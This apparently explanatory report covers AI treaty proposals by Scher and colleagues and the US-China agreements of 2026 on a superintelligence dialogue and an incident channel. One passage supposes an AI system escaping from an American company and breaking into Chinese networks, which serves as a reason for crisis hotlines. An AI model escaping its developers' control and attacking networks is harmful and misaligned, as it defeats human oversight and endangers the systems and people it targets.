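Scher and colleagues recognise that letting countries keep their chips could make a breakout too fast to stop. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues let countries keep the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and hope that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough.

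They also acknowledge that there isn't enough political support for such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages. Scher and colleagues take the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as their starting point. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that the book defends its claim that superintelligence would be catastrophic far more fully than its claims that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that countries must adopt one now.

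### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents. American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI alongside trade shortly before Xi's state visit in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' later announcements. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same two measures but used the term "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence".

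These passages contain no limits on AI development, no inspections and no penalties. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports.

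A hotline could do this even without limits on development. If an AI system escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese networks, the US government could explain that it had not ordered an attack. A country whose training run failed could ask about sabotage before retaliating. Either government might lie, so an explanation would be more credible if it came with evidence the other could check.

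Both governments said the next session of the dialogue would take place by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it did. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish basic safeguards when they met in Shenzhen. Neither government appears to have published any binding limits.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Within weeks they agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests, but they took another nine years to agree on limits for long-range missiles.
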